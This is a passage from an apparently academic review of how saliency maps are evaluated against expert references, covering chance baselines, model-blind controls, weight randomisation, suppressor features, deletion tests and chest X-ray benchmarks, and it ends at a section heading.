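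A tile has 256 by 256 pixels, so the top 1% is about 655 pixels. If those pixels were scattered at random and the tumour covered only 1% of the tile, at least one of them would land on the tumour more than 99% of the time. The true chance level is lower because Oh and colleagues used a variant of Grad-CAM, which highlights compact patches. It increases with the size of the tumour and the area that counts as highlighted. The score can still rank networks tested under the same rule, and the infrared networks scored lower than the others, which fits other signs that they used little spatial detail. But a high score doesn't show that a network relied mainly on the tumour. *Explanation-Aware Learning* has a similarly lenient score, which counts an annotated box as covered if the map highlights any relevant portion of it, but reports it alongside two stricter ones.

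The hypergeometric formula assumes that every set of five columns is equally likely, but in real data, related columns tend to score high together. Suppose the 20 columns form four blocks of five closely related columns, a map always highlights a whole block, and the ruling names one block. A map that highlights a block at random then matches all five columns a quarter of the time, while the formula gives a probability of 1 in 15,504. The average overlap is 1.25 columns in both cases, but large matches are far more common than the formula predicts. Pixels have the same problem, since neighbouring pixels nearly always get similar scores.

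Measuring the chance level avoids such assumptions. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, studied networks that use ultrasound video to estimate how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Their score is the share of the highlighted area that lies inside an expert's tracing of the left ventricle. To find the chance level, they generated random maps for each case, processed them exactly as they did the real ones, and averaged the results.

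The chance level was 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose ventricles take up less of the picture. On Han and Kim's 7-by-7 grid, that is about eight and six of the 49 cells. They argue that researchers usually take the ventricle's share of the image as the chance level without measuring anything. This can be wrong because, for example, Han and Kim count a cell as part of the ventricle if more than 20% of it lies inside the tracing, which makes the target larger than the tracing.

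On the adult videos, overlap was 3.55 times the chance level for one network and 4.20 times for another. Retraining the first network with different random starting values changed its overlap by around 6%, which means small gaps between networks deserve little weight.

### Maps made without the model

Random maps are easy to beat. Photographers put the subject in the middle, and objects have visible outlines, so a map can highlight the evidence fairly often without any information about the classifier. *READ* attributes the high scores of its own simple controls to the fact that annotated objects tend to be near the centre of the image. Model-blind controls are a better comparison. These are maps made without using the model but with the kind of structure that real maps and real evidence share.

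*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports a thorough comparison of this kind. Online marketplaces approve refunds based on customers' photographs, which image generators have made easy to fake. The researchers built a detector for AI-generated review photographs and asked whether a saliency map could serve as evidence alongside the detector's verdict, for instance when a customer appeals.

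Their test set has 368 photographs that an AI tool edited in one place, each with a mask showing the region the tool was meant to change. The tool inserted an object in 183 of them and repainted part of the picture in the other 185. For the main comparison, they sampled 200 photographs and made 18 maps of each. Nine maps came from published methods, six came from their own methods, and three were controls: random noise, a blob at the centre, and an edge filter that marks sharp changes in brightness.

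The table shows the controls and some of the other maps. The region ensemble combines three of the paper's own methods, which work on groups of similar neighbouring pixels. Pool decomposition, also the paper's own, splits the detector's internal summary of the image into contributions from parts of the image. The last column gives the results of a deletion test, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Map | Average precision | Relevance mass | Pointing game | Deletion: advantage over noise |
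|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.170 | 0.168 | 0.075 | – |
| Centre blob | 0.462 | 0.216 | 0.560 | 0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) |
| Edge filter | 0.380 | 0.252 | 0.650 | 0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) |
| Region ensemble | 0.466 | 0.226 | 0.440 | 0.155 (0.124 to 0.193) |
| Occlusion | 0.256 | 0.287 | 0.605 | 0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) |
| Attention rollout | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.420 | 0.159 (0.126 to 0.197) |
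| Integrated gradients | 0.180 | 0.207 | 0.170 | 0.119 (0.088 to 0.158) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.112 | 0.084 | 0.098 | 0.006 (−0.034 to 0.053) |
| Pool decomposition | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.240 | 0.045 (0.019 to 0.073) |

On the pointing game, the edge filter scored 0.650, higher than every method that returned usable maps for all 200 photographs. The best of those methods, occlusion, scored 0.605. Another method, RISE, scored 0.800, but on only five photographs, because its other maps had no positive scores.

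The region ensemble had the highest average precision, 0.466, but the centre blob nearly matched it at 0.462. Kuturin and colleagues calculated bootstrap intervals by drawing photographs from the sample at random, allowing repeats, and recomputing the average 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results ran from 0.425 to 0.506 for the ensemble and from 0.420 to 0.504 for the blob. The ensemble scored nearly three times as high as random noise, so it would have looked excellent if noise had been the only comparison.

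These intervals are probably a little too narrow. Many of the 368 edits share a background photograph, so there are only 217 distinct scenes, and two edits of the same scene aren't independent evidence. In a separate run on all 368 edits, resampling whole scenes instead of single photographs widened the intervals by 5% to 64% but didn't change the order of the methods.

The ensemble and the blob tie on average, but they tend to succeed on different photographs. The blob does well on large edits, which almost inevitably cover the centre. On the eight largest edits, it scored 0.925 against the ensemble's 0.743. On 58 small edits, covering 1% to 5% of the picture, the ensemble led by 0.336 to 0.290. The run on all 368 edits, which used an earlier version of the detector, found a clearer lead for the ensemble on small edits, of 0.098 (0.026 to 0.169). The region ensemble therefore finds something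 that a blob can't, but the overall average doesn't show this, so an evaluator with enough cases should report results by the size of the reference region.

The scores also depend on how one counts the photographs that the detector missed, since it flagged only 75 of the 200 as fake. Kuturin and colleagues had decided in advance to publish a second set of scores that counts every missed photograph as zero. The ensemble's average precision then falls from 0.466 to 0.200, against 0.175 for the blob and 0.060 for noise. The first set is more useful for comparing maps, and the second for judging what a moderator would receive.

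Even the code that aligns the map with the mask can distort the result. The detector receives only a central square of each photograph, but the scoring code at first stretched the map over the whole frame. When Kuturin and colleagues corrected this, the ensemble's average precision on all 368 edits rose from 0.398 to 0.489.

### Deletion results from the same study

For the deletion test, Kuturin and colleagues blurred each photograph in steps, starting with the areas the map ranked highest, and averaged how far the detector's output fell. They then subtracted the result for random noise and counted a map as working only if the whole interval for the difference lay above zero.

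Twelve of the other 17 maps passed on the edited photographs, while the centre blob and the edge filter did not. This ranking looks quite different from the overlap rankings. Occlusion was near the top, although its average precision was far below the blob's. Pool decomposition passed even though its average precision was lower than random noise's. Eight maps passed on a further 60 images that were wholly AI-generated. On these, the blob did worse than noise, which means that blurring the centre affected the detector less than blurring random places.

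This makes sense if an image generator leaves subtle texture patterns across the whole picture, since a detector can respond to them anywhere, including outside the mask. In that case, high overlap with the edited region is neither necessary nor sufficient for a map to identify what affects the detector's output.

The deletion results have limits too. Occlusion works by blurring patches, so a test that blurs patches favours it. On the earlier detector, Kuturin and colleagues also replaced the deleted areas with an average colour. The estimated advantage of their region-based maps changed from negative to positive, though neither result was clearly different from zero. That detector still relied heavily on traces of file compression and called 96 of 100 edited photographs real. No map beat noise on those photographs. The ranking therefore holds for one detector and one way of deleting. They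 recommend the region ensemble "as a localiser, not an explanation".

### Why the edit masks were loose

The reference can be imperfect even though the location of each edit is known. A mask records where the tool was supposed to make changes, but image generators sometimes alter pixels outside it. Kuturin and colleagues compared each photograph before and after editing to see which pixels had changed.

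The median share of the changed area that lay outside the mask was 34.5% for the 183 insertions, all made with OpenAI's gpt-image-2, but only 1.14% for flux and 0.19% for bria, the two repainting tools. In 37 of the 368 photographs, more of the change lay outside the mask than inside. In fifteen, the tool had regenerated the whole frame instead of making a local edit.

A map that correctly marks altered pixels outside the mask loses points. Kuturin and colleagues therefore use their overlap scores to compare methods, not as absolute measures of quality. Even these comparisons can be biased if the error favours one kind of map. For example, most of the small edits came from gpt-image-2, so the group in which the ensemble beat the blob also has the loosest masks.

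References from rulings and experts have the same problem. A regulator may name a whole trading day when the manipulation took an hour, and a radiologist may draw a large box around a small lesion. A map that highlights only the hour or the lesion then scores badly on intersection over union, but its precision and relevance mass remain high.

### A human score as the ceiling

The chance level is the bottom of the scale, and the top is rarely 1, because even a second expert wouldn't match a loose or debatable reference perfectly. The annotators of English hate speech in the previous section had an overlap of only 0.35 with each other. An overlap of 0.35 looks poor on its own, but a saliency map with that score would agree with the annotators about as well as they agree among themselves.

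The ceiling is the score another expert gets on the same task, measured the same way, without having seen the reference. The expert's answer must also be in the form the metric scores. For the pointing game, the expert marks one point. Chapagai and colleagues report that radiologists who did this on chest X-rays hit the reference region 88.8% of the time, while Grad-CAM hit it at most 57.5% of the time. An expert who draws an outline hasn't ranked the pixels inside it, so comparing that outline with a map's average precision would be unfair.

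With both ends of the scale, one can express a map's score as a share of the distance between them:

$$\frac{\text{map} - \text{chance}}{\text{expert} - \text{chance}}.$$

In the example with 20 columns, the map found three of the five named columns, where 1.25 would be expected by chance. If a second lawyer, asked to pick the five most relevant columns, chose four of those in the ruling, the map's share would be (3 − 1.25)/(4 − 1.25), or 64%. If the lawyer chose only three, the map would do as well as the lawyer, and its two misses would be due more to the ruling or its translation into columns than to the map.

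Kuturin and colleagues ran no such human test, so it is hard to say whether an average precision of 0.466 is good. Human performance may not be a useful ceiling for this task anyway. In an informal quiz among themselves, the researchers could tell fake photographs from real ones only about 60% to 70% of the time, and pointing to the altered region is presumably harder.

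## Whether a match shows that the model used the feature

A saliency map can score higher than every model-blind control and nearly as well as a second expert without showing that the model relied on the features in the finding. A map can also miss the finding because it correctly shows that the model relied on something else. The table lists the main ways either can happen.

| Result | Possible cause | Example |
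|---|---|---|
| Match without reliance | The feature is visually prominent | A lesion is the brightest spot on a scan, and the method favours bright spots |
| Match without reliance | The feature is correlated with one the model used | A model uses an option's implied volatility, and the map also credits its price |
| Match without reliance | The map barely depends on the model | The method traces outlines, and the expert circled an object with a clear outline |
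| Mismatch, but faithful map | The model uses a shortcut | A newsgroup classifier relies on message headers |
| Mismatch, but faithful map | The model uses a suppressor | A diagnostic model uses age to correct a blood pressure reading |
| Mismatch, but faithful map | The finding leaves out real evidence | A regulator proved its case with three facts and did not record a fourth |

Correlation between inputs can cause a match even when the saliency scores are calculated exactly. For example, suppose a model outputs its first input, $f(x) = x_1$, and the second input is always a copy of the first. Because $x_2$ reveals the value of $x_1$, the SHAP formula gives each a score of $(x_1 - E[x_1])/2$, although the model ignores $x_2$. If a regulator named only $x_2$, half of the map's weight would match the regulator's finding. Some versions of SHAP ignore correlations when filling in unknown features,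 and they give $x_2$ a score of zero.

Shortcuts are features that correlate with the outcome in the training data without being evidence of it. Kuturin and colleagues found one in their data on faked review photographs, where the genuine photographs were stored as WebP files and the fakes as JPEGs. Their strongest model scored 0.9999 out of 1 on photographs of products it had not seen in training, but only 0.7254 once the researchers converted the fakes to WebP. A faithful map of that model would have marked compression traces wherever they lay, so it would not have matched an expert's circle around the forged object. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) describes a similar problem with partly repainted pictures. The repainting software slightly distorts the whole picture, and detectors respond to that distortion instead of the repainted region.

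### The watermark experiment

Prominence is hard to rule out as the cause of a match, because evidence in images often does stand out. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, separated prominence from usefulness by adding the same translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs. They had 4,800 photographs of each animal and trained networks to tell them apart in three settings:

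| Training setting | Dogs with watermark | Cats with watermark | What the watermark indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 80% | 20% | Probably a dog |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | Nothing |
| No watermark | 0% | 0% | Nothing, and it is new to the network |

The networks trained in the confounded setting relied on the watermark. Their AUROC, the chance that a network ranks a random dog and a random cat in the correct order, was 0.92 on test photographs with the same watermark pattern as the training photographs. It fell to 0.79 when watermarks were equally common on both animals. Networks trained in the balanced setting scored 0.89 on both test sets.

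A saliency method that shows what a network has learned should therefore give the watermark much more weight in the confounded networks. Clark and colleagues tested five methods: integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, the older Deconvolution method, and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the network's output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs. For each test photograph, with and without the watermark, they divided the average saliency score in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image.

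This ratio was around 1 without the watermark and around 2 with it, in all three settings. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio (R²), depending on the method. Whether a network came from the confounded or the balanced setting explained at most 3%. The difference between these two settings was in the expected direction, but far too small to help someone looking at a map. Even an edge filter reacted strongly to the watermark (39%).

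The training setting explained more of the variation, 8% to 31%, when the comparison included the networks that had never seen a watermark. But this was mostly because these networks gave the watermark the most weight.

Clark and colleagues also repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright pixels had low ones. The pictures held the same information, and the networks were about as accurate as before. Yet the watermark now lowered the scores in its area under gradient-based SHAP, one version of LRP, and two of the three settings for integrated gradients. These methods roughly multiply each gradient by the pixel's value, so a pixel stored as a small number tends to get a small score whatever the network has learned.

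The paper's conclusion that the maps are largely independent of the model seems a little too strong. The AUROC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to between 0.85 and 0.87 on test sets with watermarks, so the watermark did affect their output and a faithful map should give it some weight. The study also used only one type of network and the methods' default settings. But it shows that we can't tell from a high score whether a model has learned to treat a feature as evidence. A match on an inconspicuous feature is therefore stronger evidence that the model used that feature than a match on the brightest object in the picture would be.

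### The horse pictures of 2019

The watermark experiment is relevant to a well-known case in which a saliency map helped to expose a shortcut. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues examined an image classifier trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. For some horse pictures, the LRP map concentrated on the lower left corner, which contained a source tag. The researchers had not known that about a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

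Clark and colleagues found high scores on watermarks in networks that relied on them, but about equally high scores in networks for which the watermark was useless. The map of the horse picture could therefore have looked the same if the classifier had learned nothing from the tag, although people often take this case as evidence that saliency maps reveal what a model has learned.

However, Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited pictures to test whether the classifier used the tag. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures made the classifier's decision much weaker, and pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". These edits show that the classifier used the tag, and they would show it even without the map, which only suggested where to cut.

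They also trained a neural network on the same collection. Its map highlighted the horse and rider, and cutting out the tag hardly changed the network's output. So the maps were right about both models, which is some evidence that LRP doesn't merely highlight whatever is prominent. The evidence is limited, though, because it comes from a few pictures, and the classifier that used the tag was an older kind of model, not a neural network.

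### Randomising the model's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a map depends on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map after each step. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so if the map stays the same, its agreement with a finding can't be evidence about what the model learned.

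Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when the scores' signs were included, the correlation with the original map dropped to about zero. Someone who expects the bird to matter could easily accept such a map as an explanation.

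In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised them. If a method gives the same map for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the map can't explain how the inputs relate to the labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses.

Some recent methods still fail the weight test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that SplitLRP's maps before and after randomising three layers had a rank correlation of about 1.00. The maps in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) resemble the output of an edge filter, but they changed greatly after full randomisation, when their average intersection over union with the original maps was only 0.042. A map's appearance is therefore a poor guide to whether it depends on the model.

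The result of a randomisation test can also depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the overlap between a map's top 10% of patches before and after randomisation was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The cosine similarity was still 0.963, which on its own would suggest a clear failure. The overlap is more informative because almost any two smooth maps have high cosine similarity.

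With matched cases, an evaluator can also score the randomised network's maps against the finding. Suppose the real map has 47% of its weight on the reference features and maps from randomised networks average 45%. Almost all of the agreement then comes from the image and the method rather than from anything the model learned. A large gap is more encouraging, but a map can change with the weights and still mark the wrong features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that passing the randomisation tests is necessary but not sufficient.

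### Features that help without being evidence

A suppressor is a feature that has no association with the outcome, but a good model still uses it to cancel noise in another feature. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model needs the patient's age to judge whether a reading is high. A faithful saliency map would therefore mark both features, even though a doctor would list only blood pressure as a finding.

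They also give a small example in which one can work out the weights. The outcome $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and there are two features:

$$X_1 = Y + H_1, \qquad X_2 = H_2.$$

The noise terms $H_1$ and $H_2$ are normally distributed with mean zero, standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and correlation $c$. The second feature is pure noise and says nothing about $Y$. But it does say something about the noise in the first feature, since the best prediction of $H_1$ from $X_2$ is $(c s_1/s_2)X_2$. Subtracting this prediction gives

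$$X_1 - \frac{c s_1}{s_2}X_2 = Y + \Big(H_1 - \frac{c s_1}{s_2}H_2\Big).$$

The variance of the remaining noise is $s_1^2(1-c^2)$ instead of $s_1^2$, so this combination is a better guide to $Y$ than $X_1$ alone. The weights of the best linear classifier are therefore

$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\frac{c s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(c s_1/s_2)^2}},$$

where $\alpha$ only scales the weights so that their squares sum to 1.

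Suppose the noise variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and the correlation is 0.8. Then $c s_1/s_2$ is about 1.01, so the classifier gives $X_2$ slightly more weight than $X_1$, even though $X_2$ alone predicts no better than chance. Using $X_2$ alongside $X_1$ raises the classifier's accuracy from 87% to 97%. A gradient map of this classifier shows its weights, so it marks $X_2$ at least as strongly as $X_1$. If an expert names only $X_1$, half of the map's weight counts as an error, even though the map is faithful.

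Many other methods also credit suppressors, including LIME, integrated gradients, LRP and common versions of SHAP, and so does the deletion test. Setting $X_2$ to zero lowers accuracy back to 87%, which correctly shows that the model depends on $X_2$, but that dependence doesn't make $X_2$ evidence.

A mismatch can therefore mean that the model has a serious flaw or that it is doing something sensible. One way to tell is to check whether the unexpected feature is associated with the outcome by itself. The word "Posting" in the newsgroup data was strongly associated with atheism, so it was a shortcut. Age, the suppressor in the blood pressure example, would show no association. The difference matters because removing a suppressor makes a model less accurate. It also matters in discrimination cases because, as Haufe and colleagues point out, a model may give weight to a protected attribute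 such as race solely to remove its influence from other features. It is unclear whether a court would accept that justification.

### PatternLocal, a repair for suppressors

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives an example with a signal $s$ and an unrelated disturbance $d$. The features are $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$, so a linear model can recover the signal exactly by computing $x_1 - x_2$. The weights, 1 and −1, make the two features look equally important. An earlier correction for linear models scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output instead of by its weight. The output here is $s$, which has zero covariance with $x_2$, so $x_2$ scores zero.

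Their own method, PatternLocal, extends this to non-linear models. It starts with a simple linear explanation of one prediction, such as LIME's, with weights $w$. It applies those weights to the training examples, which gives an approximate output $\tilde{y} = w^\top x$ for each, and then scores feature $j$ by

$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, \tilde{y})}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{y}) + \lambda}.$$

The covariance and variance give more weight to training examples close to the case, and $\lambda$ keeps the result stable when there are few such examples.

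Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on a toy problem with features $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where the outcome is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. LIME, a version of SHAP and the gradient all assigned substantial importance to the suppressor $x_3$, while PatternLocal assigned it almost none. Their proof that PatternLocal's score for $x_3$ is exactly zero assumes that the covariances near the case equal those in the whole dataset, which is reasonable for a large neighbourhood. In a very small one, the features are nearly uncorrelated, so the correction disappears and PatternLocal returns the original weights.

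PatternLocal's benchmark results are mixed. On images with simple shapes hidden in noise, it clearly beat the other saliency methods when the shapes interacted or moved. But when the shapes moved and the noise was correlated, it did no better than edge filters, and sometimes worse. On brain scans with artificial lesions, it did worse than the gradient methods and the edge filters. About 97% of its weight fell outside the lesions, compared with 89% for integrated gradients. It led on one measure, the distance between the map's weight and the lesions, but only when the comparison was limited to regions with scores above 0.9. The researchers also tuned PatternLocal's settings on examples with known answers, which isn't possible when the right answer is unknown.

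Martin and Haufe (*cc-Shapley*, 2026) object that repairs of this kind look at one feature at a time. Suppose two fair coins each count as +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and the outcome is their product. Neither coin alone gives any information about the outcome, but together they determine it. (The printed example uses 0 and 1, but with those values each coin alone does give some information.) The objection seems weaker against PatternLocal than against the older linear repair, because in the toy problem PatternLocal credited $x_1$ and $x_2$ although neither predicts the outcome alone.

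Martin and Haufe's alternative uses knowledge of what causes what. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Diabetes adds 40 to the glucose reading and each gram of carbohydrate adds 0.4, so 100 grams of carbohydrate raise the reading as much as the disease does. With ordinary Shapley values, a large breakfast counts as evidence against diabetes, because it explains a high reading. Martin and Haufe instead consider what would happen if someone set the glucose level directly, and breakfast then gets an attribution of zero. This solves the problem, but it requires a causal diagram of the features, which probably few evaluators will have.

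PatternLocal also changes what a match means, because it lowers the scores of some features that the model's output depends on. It is perhaps most useful alongside an ordinary saliency map. A feature that scores high on the ordinary map and near zero with PatternLocal may well be a suppressor, and the evaluator can then check its association with the outcome.

### Deleting features

The deletion test checks more directly whether the model relied on the parts that the map scores highest. It removes those parts first, and if the map is faithful, the model's confidence should fall quickly, giving a small area under the confidence curve. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring parts first.

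The difficulty is that something has to take the place of the deleted part. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested how much this choice matters for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They replaced patches of the scan with an extreme black value, an extreme white value, or the darkest value in that scan. Their fourth option, attention masking, stops the transformer from drawing on a patch at all, so no replacement is needed. The table shows the area under the confidence curve for some of their methods, where lower is better:

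| Order of deletion | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all the maps look about as good as a random order, and HiResCAM looks slightly worse. With attention masking, all three are clearly better than random. Poolpol and colleagues suspect that the black patches make the scan so unlike the training data that the model's confidence collapses whichever patches are blacked out first, which is the problem Sundararajan and colleagues raised. An evaluator who tried only black patches might have concluded that none of the maps was faithful.

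They recommend attention masking for transformers. This seems right, but the evidence comes from one model that classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. The study also shows why agreement can't replace the deletion test. In the malignant case they illustrate, every class-specific method produced a map that marked the lesion, yet the methods' average deletion scores differed considerably. Some maps in the study of faked review photographs also did well on deletion despite poor overlap.

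Developers can also design a map to do well on the test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) is about optimising the insertion and deletion curves directly. Such a map gets a good deletion score partly because it was built to, so the score would be more convincing if the test used a replacement that the developers hadn't used.

Deletion can also miss a model's reliance on a feature. If two features carry the same information and the model can use either, removing one changes its output little, so it makes sense to remove closely related features together.

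For matched cases, a useful test is to delete the reference features, whether or not the map highlights them. If removing the evidence a regulator named leaves the output unchanged, the model probably didn't need it for that decision, and a match between the map and the ruling is misleading. A change in the output is meaningful only when compared with a control, such as removing the same number of other, equally prominent features. The comparison should also include cases without a finding, since a feature may matter to the model in every case.

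### An audit of insider-threat detectors

*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) shows how much these comparisons can change the conclusion. Its detectors look for workers who misuse their access, for instance by copying confidential files before leaving. The main detector, a language model trained on written logs of ordinary working days, gives a day a high score if it predicts that day's log badly. The data come from a simulated organisation in which some workers misbehave on scripted days, and these incident days serve as the independent finding.

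The explanations in this study are patterns in the activity of the model's neurons, called features, rather than parts of the input. Angdembay selected five features that were more active on incident days than on the days of workers without incidents. This difference suggests that the detector may use them to recognise misconduct.

The model depends on the five selected features. Removing them inside the model raised its error in predicting the workers' behaviour on 1,362 incident days by 4.41 thousandths of a nat, a unit of information (95% interval 1.81 to 7.28). Removing them raised the error by 4.28 thousandths of a nat more than removing five other features that are often active.

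However, the model doesn't depend on these features more when there is an incident. Relative to the same control, the effect was 4.60 smaller on incident days than on matched normal days (interval 0.62 to 9.43). The features seem to help the model predict working days in general. A test on incident days alone would have looked like confirmation, which is a particular risk when only positive cases are labeled.

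The feature selection was also fragile. In a smaller simulated dataset, the five selected features were active on only 14 of 73 incident days held out from the selection, and all 14 came from two workers. Giving each worker equal weight in the selection replaced many of the features.

Angdembay then examined the choice of control in more detail. The ideal control changes the model's internal state as similarly as possible to the removal, but leaves the selected features intact. Measuring similarity requires a metric, which sets how much a change in each neuron counts. One standard metric counts all neurons equally, and another counts each change relative to the neuron's typical size. The two metrics lead to different controls, and so to different estimates of the features' effect.

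Angdembay introduces the tipping radius to measure how much this matters. It estimates the smallest change in the metric that would make the effect disappear. In 33 of 34 runs with seven language models, this radius was at most 18% of the distance between the two standard metrics. Moving the metric that far in the worst direction removed at least 58% of the effect or reversed it.

Finding the worst direction requires knowing the results. Random changes of the same size left most of the effect intact, and in the main runs, switching from one standard metric to the other changed the effect's size by 1% to 46% but not its sign. An auditor who picks a standard metric in good faith is therefore unlikely to erase the effect. But someone who wants a particular verdict could search for a metric that produces it, and the usual random checks would not reveal how fragile the result was. Angdembay recommends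 choosing the metric before seeing any results and reporting the tipping radius with them.

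## Whether a match shows that the decision is right

A classifier's decision can be wrong even when its saliency map faithfully shows what it used and marks the same region as an expert. For example, a network may detect a real shadow on a chest X-ray but classify it as a tumour when it is pneumonia. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, looked for such cases among X-rays on which several radiologists had drawn boxes around abnormalities. When the three networks they tested gave the wrong finding, the maps still put more weight on real abnormalities than an uninformative map would. The networks also missed abnormalities that their maps had marked, and these cases made up 51% of one network's misses.

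Users may still take a sensible map as a sign that the decision is right. In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, one radiologist said that a heatmap "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw".

A match could make it more likely that the decision is right without guaranteeing it. To test this, researchers need many cases in which they know both where the evidence is and whether the decision was right. Chest X-rays are a good source because radiologists have outlined thousands of findings on X-rays in public collections.

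### The 2022 benchmark

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on a test set of 668 X-rays of 500 patients from Stanford Hospital. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding as the reference. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, to show how closely human experts can match the reference.

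All seven methods did worse than the radiologists overall. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but its intersection over union was on average 24% below theirs, and its peak hit the reference region 29% less often. The gaps were largest for lung lesions, at 76% and 66%. Grad-CAM tended to do worst, relative to the radiologists, on findings that were small, elongated or irregular. Saporta and colleagues suspect that this is partly because Grad-CAM's coarse grid is stretched over an image about 2,000 pixels wide. On two findings that tend to be diffuse, collapsed lung tissue and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), Grad-CAM overlapped the reference better than the radiologists did.

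A network can also classify well without a good match. One network recognised pacemakers, tubes and other devices almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.969, yet Grad-CAM's peak fell on the device only 36% of the time. It's unclear whether the network or the map caused the mismatch.

Saporta and colleagues also found that overlap tended to be higher when the network was more confident (a rank correlation of 0.285). Part of this correlation is built in, because they blanked the map whenever the network's probability fell below a cut-off, and a blank map can't overlap with anything. When they measured hits instead and used only X-rays with the finding, confidence and localisation were positively correlated for four of the ten findings. If agreement mostly follows confidence, it adds little to the network's own confidence as evidence that the decision is right.

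### Testing for errors at three sites

In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues directly tested whether saliency maps can reveal a network's errors. They trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network that builds up its prediction from small local patterns, and ViT-B/16, a transformer, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then tested both networks on X-rays from new NIH patients, from Stanford, and from two hospitals in Hanoi.

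Each pair of an X-ray and a possible finding counts as one decision, so each network makes 303,768 decisions. A network flags a finding when the finding's predicted probability exceeds a threshold chosen on NIH data.

| Site | X-rays | Decisions per network | Source of the correct answers | Wrong flags, convolutional / transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 21,834 | 262,008 | Text of radiology reports | 64% / 66% |
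| Stanford | 720 | 5,760 | Consensus of three or five radiologists | 47% / 49% |
| Hanoi | 3,000 | 36,000 | Consensus of five radiologists | 57% / 63% |

Many of the flags were wrong, so a warning sign would have been useful. The thresholds also transferred badly between sites. The convolutional network caught 42% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but less than 1% at Stanford, although it still ranked the Stanford X-rays fairly well. Each network therefore made a different mix of errors at each site.

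Chapagai and colleagues first repeated the comparison with radiologists on 520 Stanford findings. The convolutional network produced the best Grad-CAM hit rate given earlier, 57.5% against the radiologists' 88.8%, while the transformer reached only 38.1%. The hit rate also depended heavily on the type of finding. For the convolutional network, the peak hit 96% of enlarged hearts at NIH but only 5% of pleural thickenings (thickened lining around the lung) in Hanoi.

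If agreement is associated with correct decisions, the hit rate should be higher for findings the network caught than for all findings. At Stanford it was higher for the convolutional network (69% against 54%) but lower for the transformer (15% against 37%). The lower rate for the transformer may be due to Grad-CAM, whose maps of that network agreed poorly with those from LIME and SHAP.

This comparison covers only real findings. A false alarm has no reference region, since a radiologist who sees no tumour doesn't outline one. Court rulings and regulators' orders have the same problem because they provide only positive labels. To predict errors, an evaluator needs a measure of agreement that works for both right and wrong decisions.

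Chapagai and colleagues used enrichment, which here measures how strongly a map concentrates on the chest. Software can outline the chest on any X-ray, and nearly everything that radiologists mark lies inside it. But enrichment is a weak test of agreement, because a map that marks the wrong lung can score as high as one that marks the lesion.

They specified three hypotheses before the analysis:

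1. Maps of the same finding are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
2. Maps of wrong flags are less concentrated on the chest than maps of correct flags.
3. Adding enrichment to the network's confidence helps to detect errors at a new hospital.

In like-for-like comparisons, the convolutional network's maps were less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and for four of ten in Hanoi, and more concentrated for none. The transformer's maps shifted in both directions. A hospital might use such shifts to detect that its images differ from the training data, but the shifts don't show whether the decisions have become less reliable.

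### Why enrichment barely separated right from wrong flags

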